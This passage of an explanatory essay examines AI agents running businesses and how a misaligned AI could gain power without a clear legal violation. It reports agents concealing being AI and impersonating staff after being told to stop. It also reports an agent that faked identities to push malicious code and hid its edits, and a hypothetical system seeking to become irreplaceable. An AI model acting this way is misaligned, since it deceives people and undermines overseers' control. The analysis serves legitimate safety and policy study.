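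Rules on AI use are more relevant, but they mostly cover direct contact with the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires labels on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A draft that an official reads and adopts could fall within that exception. A California law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law does not mention hiring, and an AI agent in San Francisco later failed to identify itself as an AI when hiring.

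### AI agents that have run businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run some of the best-documented trials. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves, and the company secretly acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. At one point the agent claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon.

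Newer models did better in the second phase, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic (2025) still did not let the agent pay suppliers, so that a person would check every purchase. The agent was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A second agent, acting as chief executive, had enthusiastically approved the deal. Anthropic noted that the two shared many blind spots because they used the same model, which is a good reason not to count one AI system's approval as an independent check on another.

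The shopkeeping agent also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.

Later agents did have that authority. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card. The three-year lease cost $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so Andon Labs had committed to paying far more than the agent could spend. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people signed the lease and helped with permits.

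Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two, but did not tell them at first that their manager would be an AI system. SFist presents this as an oversight. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own post, describes it as a choice Luna made when disclosure seemed likely to hurt recruitment. If the summary is right, a reminder to disclose would not be enough, because the agent had a reason to stay silent.

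In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision was easy to defend, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of its own lateness policy and had to be reminded of it. Andon Labs was the legal employer throughout. It guaranteed the workers' pay and promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI system's judgment alone, though its statement added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

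Andon Labs had also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by another agent, Mona. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) adds that Mona filed the food licensing and tax paperwork. A person probably had to approve some of this, because many Swedish official services require a digital identity that banks issue only to individuals.

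Mona's purchases included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. A supplier would have had little reason to suspect a mistake, so the café would probably have had to pay even under UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected actions.

Mona's emails to the city's alcohol licensing department are more worrying. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote in the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did it again under another colleague's name. The employees became proxies without agreeing to it, and the officials could not tell from the signature that they were dealing with software. Mona was pursuing an ordinary business goal, so an AI system can have a reason to conceal what it is even without a hidden plan.

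The commercial results are less impressive. Business Today described Andon Market as reportedly profitable in April, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local newspaper's report, says that by September it had no customers and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees the shop as little more than marketing for Andon Labs. The company has an interest in publicity, but it has also reported its agents' failures, such as impersonating a colleague, which do not obviously help its marketing. In each business, people or companies with legal personality still signed the lease, employed the staff and bore the losses.

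### Whether AI systems should have legal rights

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to other nonhuman entities, such as animals and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or officers. The main argument for these laws is that if an AI system were a legal person, the company that built it could blame the system for any harm, and the victim might be left suing a defendant with no money.

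A ban on AI personhood does not prevent software from controlling a company, because the company is already a legal person. Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors is more direct, but it would not stop a human director from following an AI system's instructions.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for the opposite policy in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider future AI systems that have goals of their own and are capable enough to threaten people. Humans could switch such a system off or change its goals at any time, so it would have a reason to strike first. Humans would know this, so they would also have a reason to strike first. The numbers below are illustrative, with the humans' payoff listed first and the AI system's second.

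| | AI system stays peaceful | AI system attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI system each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. A promise not to switch the system off would not help, because humans would still gain by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which would let the two sides trade. If trade is worth 2 to each side, it raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 5, which is more than the 4 either side would get by attacking a peaceful partner.

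Trade makes peace stable in this example but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it gets 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful. Peace is also stable only if trade is worth more than an attacker could win. If the AI system became strong enough to gain 10 by attacking, trade worth 2 would not deter it, and property it had lawfully acquired might have helped it become that strong.

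A compromise would be for AI systems to act through companies that humans own, so that courts always had an identifiable defendant with assets. This would make it easier to compensate victims, but the owners would need enough knowledge and authority to overrule the system, which Bayern's operating agreements would take away.

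## How an AI system could gain power without a clear legal violation

An AI system that works only through human-owned companies could still gain influence if people kept approving what it recommended. This would be worrying if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend. No AI system is known to have taken power this way, so anyone assessing the risk has to rely on comparisons with human leaders, experiments on persuasion and a few incidents.

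### Which methods carry over

Some of the methods that Orbán, Erdoğan and other leaders used have closer equivalents for an AI system than others.

| What leaders did | Nearest equivalent for an AI system | How close the match is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amended the constitution | Getting people to loosen its terms of service, mandate and permissions | Weak: someone else must make each change, and it binds only those who agree |
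| Captured the courts | Influencing the auditors and evaluators who check it | Partial: auditors can be misled, but they don't have the final word |
| Tilted elections | Controlling the information that decision-makers see | Fairly close: people still choose, but from options the system has selected |
| Enforced the law selectively | Checking some suppliers or customers more strictly than others | Fairly close, where organisations use it for such checks |
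| Moved assets to friendly owners | Making companies dependent on it | Close: contracts and habits outlast the people who approved them |

Constitutional amendment has the weakest parallel in AI systems. When Fidesz amended Hungary's constitution, everyone there had to obey the new text, including people who had voted against the party. A change to an AI system's permissions affects only the organisation that grants it, and ordinary law still applies to whatever the system then does.

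Auditors also have less authority than judges. Poland's captured Tribunal could declare the government's acts lawful, but an auditor gives an opinion that a regulator can reject. The comparison is closer if auditors rely on the same AI model as the companies they check, because they may share its blind spots, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop trial did.

The parallel between an AI system and Orbán's allies is closest for property and contracts, because his allies did not need the state's authority to keep what they had received. Mediaworks could stop printing *Népszava* because it controlled the presses. A company that runs its purchasing through one AI system may come to depend on it as *Népszava* depended on those presses, especially after the staff who used to do the work have left.

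### A hypothetical case

Suppose a software company sells an AI system that helps organisations choose suppliers, and 300 hospitals, city councils and businesses buy it. Because of a fault in its training, the system has the unintended goal of becoming hard to replace, and the company doesn't know this. The system never makes a false statement, and a person approves every extension of its role.

| What people approve | Who could object, and on what ground | Why the objection would probably fail | What only the combined effect reveals |
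| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers follow its advice on suppliers | A losing bidder, for unfair treatment | Either bidder was a reasonable choice | The same suppliers win close decisions everywhere |
| Finance directors let it make small purchases | A shareholder or auditor, for poor supervision | Directors may delegate, and results have been good | The total amount it spends |
| Organisations sign seven-year contracts for it | A rival software company, under competition law | Each customer compared offers and chose freely | Too few customers are left for a rival to grow |
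| Auditors use it to check tenders | A professional body, for lack of independence | The rules mainly cover an auditor's ties to the client, not shared software | The system is checking its own advice |
| A ministry adopts purchasing rules it drafted | Rivals and citizens, for poor consultation | The ministry consulted them and officials read the draft | The rules suit the system that most public bodies already use |

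If 300 organisations each let the system spend €20 million a year, it can spend €6 billion in total, but no finance director sees more than €20 million of that. The software company could add up the total, but it has little reason to treat good sales as a warning.

The bias in the system's advice is also hard to see from inside one organisation. Say each organisation makes 50 decisions a year between two equally good suppliers, and the system steers 30 of them to suppliers tied to its software. An unbiased adviser would choose those suppliers at least that often in about one year in ten, so a manager who noticed would have no good reason to complain. Across all 300 organisations, the favoured suppliers win 9,000 of 15,000 decisions. The probability of that happening by chance is far below one in a trillion.

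Those figures would show that the advice was skewed, but not why. The favoured suppliers might have been slightly better in ways the managers did not record, or the system might have an ordinary defect. The system's growing permissions are also weak evidence of its intent, because customers give more authority to any product that works well. One lawful reform is similarly weak evidence of a leader's intent.

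The strongest legal objection is to the seven-year contracts, if the system recommended its own renewal. A human consultant who did this would normally have to disclose a conflict of interest. But customers already know that the software company profits from renewals. The undisclosed interest is the system's own, and the law does not recognise software as having interests.

### Evidence that AI systems can persuade people

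The hypothetical depends on people accepting the system's recommendations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI systems are unusually persuasive. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main test, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system, and rated it again.

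The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the researchers limited the AI system to messages of human length, written at human speed.

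The AI systems' main advantage was probably the amount of information they provided. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers slowed them down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing which partners made false claims. A manager who reads an AI system's long, detailed case for a supplier might also have difficulty noticing false claims.

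When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less if a person makes a binding decision straight away, since a seven-year contract lasts even if the manager who signed it changes their mind. It also matters less if people use an AI adviser every day, because the adviser can repeat its arguments.

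The experiments fall far short of showing that an AI system could gain power through persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nothing they decided affected an employer. The researchers had also told the AI systems to persuade, so the results show ability, not a tendency to seek influence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this. They are more concerned that the companies that supply AI systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

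### When an AI agent did break the rules

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a human's approval by deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

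In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposed change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

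AISI had created unusual conditions by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Scientific American could not question AISI's staff, so the public account is largely the institute's own.

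This incident supports only part of the hypothetical. It shows that an AI agent can treat a person's approval as an obstacle and use deception to get past it, without being told to deceive anyone. But the agent was pursuing the goal AISI had set, and it was not trying to gain lasting influence.

The response also shows what people can do when a violation is clear. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour and plans to arrange an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

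OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently reported incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorised scope. In all these cases, investigators could start from a specific forbidden act. Each of the 300 customers in the hypothetical would have a contract, a record of good service and a manager's signature, but no such act to report.

### Losing control without a scheming AI

People could also lose power even if every AI system did what its users asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. States depend on citizens for taxes, work and military service, and soldiers might refuse an order. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to respond to voters. The paper compares this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive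 to their citizens.

Elections and parliaments could continue, and politicians might still rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. An oversight board might find the results too complex to review without more AI. Competition would push institutions in this direction, because a company that insisted on checking everything could lose business to one that did not.

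*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as involving many agents and no single defining event. This makes it even harder to challenge in court than autocratic legalism, because a judge looking for an improper purpose would find only that thousands of managers each wanted to save money.

The weakness of this account is that it assumes a lot about the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or people remained better at some important kinds of work, states would still need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues support the mechanism with historical comparisons but acknowledge that nobody yet has good measures of how much influence people are losing.

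*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a different danger, in which a small group uses AI systems to take power. The group could use AI systems loyal to its leaders to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. This is closer to the human cases, because someone has a motive and benefits from the result, and a court or an opposition party could try to identify that person.

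A reader commenting on the essay argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep them under control.

### An AI system cannot change the law

Orbán could respond to a court ruling by amending the constitution, and he could say that voters had chosen him. An AI system has no votes and holds no office, so it can never make its own conduct lawful. This is the best objection to comparing the two, and it means that an AI system could not use the Hungarian method in full.

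An AI system without a mandate could still influence people who have one. If several ministries used the same system to draft laws, it would write much of the content that ministers proposed under their own authority. Parliament could still amend the drafts and the courts could review them, so the system's influence would depend on how often people changed what it wrote. They would probably change it less often as they came to rely on the system.

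### Customers can revoke its permissions

An elected leader can refuse to give up power, but a customer can usually cancel a software contract or withdraw an AI system's access. That right is less useful if the customer can't manage without the system. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training people for work they think AI will soon take over. If so, the longer an organisation uses a system, the fewer staff it will have who could do the work instead.

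Suppose each of the 300 customers suspects that biased advice costs it €2 million a year, or €10 million over five years. Leaving alone would cost €15 million, because no rival is large enough to take over smoothly. If all the customers left together, rivals could afford to expand, and leaving would cost each customer only €6 million. Compared with staying, a customer would save €4 million by leaving with the others but lose €5 million by leaving alone, so it should leave only if it thinks there is more than a 56 percent chance that the others will too.

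Groups that might resist an aggrandizer face the same problem, and a clear violation helps them because each group can expect the others to respond to it. Similarly, if the software company admitted that the advice was biased, each customer could expect the others to leave. A government could also order all the customers to switch, but it would first need to know about the bias, and it might be a customer itself.

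### Hidden purposes may already be fraud

Someone who gains control of other people's money by concealing a purpose may be committing fraud. If an AI system lied to get its permissions, its customers could probably cancel the contract for misrepresentation, even if nobody had intended to deceive them. Real agents have already misrepresented who they were: Mona, which managed the Stockholm café, wrote to officials in its colleagues' names, and the AISI agent invented identities. A misaligned system might well leave such evidence long before it gained much power.

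The objection is weaker against the hypothetical system, which says nothing false. Fraud usually requires a person who knew of the deception. The software company didn't know of any, the managers believed the advice, and the system is not a legal person. The company or the managers might have been careless, but that would be a different claim with different remedies.

Courts might change how they treat an AI system's apparent intentions. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Cambridge meeting of more than 40 scholars. They discussed judging intent by what a subject really had in mind, or by whatever intention best explains and predicts its behaviour. Most participants favoured some version of the second approach for AI systems, though many doubted that such systems have mental states at all. Under that approach, 9,000 skewed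 decisions could be evidence of intent, but a court would still have to decide who should pay.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the EU's ban on manipulative techniques can cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. But the ban applies only to manipulation that causes significant harm or is likely to. A customer steered towards an equally good supplier might struggle to show any harm.

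### Law-following AI and what it would miss

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that are loyal to their users but refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their users whenever they could get away with it. The proposal focuses on core parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on civil wrongs. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident in the proposal for AI agents that do the work of government officials, because officials are often immune from lawsuits.

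Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI systems without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the central innovation. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop worried that this approach would draw attention away from the companies that build the systems. Others doubted that a court could fairly judge an AI system without any rights, such as the right to counsel.

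Law-following AI would have helped in some of the human cases. In Poland in 2016, such a system should have refused to block publication of the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings. But when Hungary's parliament lowered the retirement age for judges, it would probably have processed the retirements until a court ruled against the law.

The system in the hypothetical would also pass, since it breaks no law. But O'Keefe and colleagues require loyalty as well as obedience, and a system with a secret goal is not loyal. The gap appears if developers make a system obey the law but fail to give it the right goals. Law-following AI is mainly a defence against users who give bad orders, so it needs another safeguard against bad goals in the system itself.

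One way to narrow the gap would be to have the system follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. The workshop left open whether it should. A system that considered purposes might decline to recommend its own seven-year renewal, but it would also gain discretion to decide what human laws were for. If it instead predicted how courts would rule, as some researchers suggest, its judgement would be only as good as theirs, and in a country with captured courts it would learn to predict rulings for the government.

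Duties of loyalty might fit the case better. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in the client's interest and avoid undisclosed conflicts. Workshop participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for imposing such duties, which could fall on the companies that provide them. Customers could then sue over the renewal advice, but each only over its own contract. Some participants suggested that AI systems could also owe duties to the general public. Those duties would cover the combined effect, but it would be unclear who could sue.

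### Counting one system's total influence

Takeover regulators already add up shareholdings that look harmless separately. A regulator could likewise add up an AI system's separate sources of influence, without having to prove bad intent. It might count how much money the system can spend without approval, how many public bodies it advises and how many of those bodies' auditors use it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI as a whole, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

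Regulators would have to count customers by underlying model as well as by the company selling it. Suppose five software companies each have 60 customers and build their products on the same model. A register of companies would show five medium-sized suppliers, but a fault in the model could affect all 300 customers. A regulator could presume that copies of a model act together, as regulators do for a parent company and its subsidiaries under takeover rules.

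That presumption would sometimes be wrong, because companies train and instruct their copies differently. The AISI incident is limited evidence that separate agents can cooperate without anyone arranging it. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

Crossing the threshold could lead the regulator to require shorter contracts, audits that do not rely on the same model, and regular periods in which customers work without the system. These periods would test whether permissions could still be revoked in practice and keep some staff able to do the work. Reaching the threshold need not be an offence, because a successful product would reach it too and a ban would punish companies for making something useful.

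Such rules would be expensive, and companies would have a reason to avoid them by splitting a model into slightly different versions. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They add that countries with such limits may fall behind those without them, so a national threshold might last only as long as voters were willing to accept that disadvantage.
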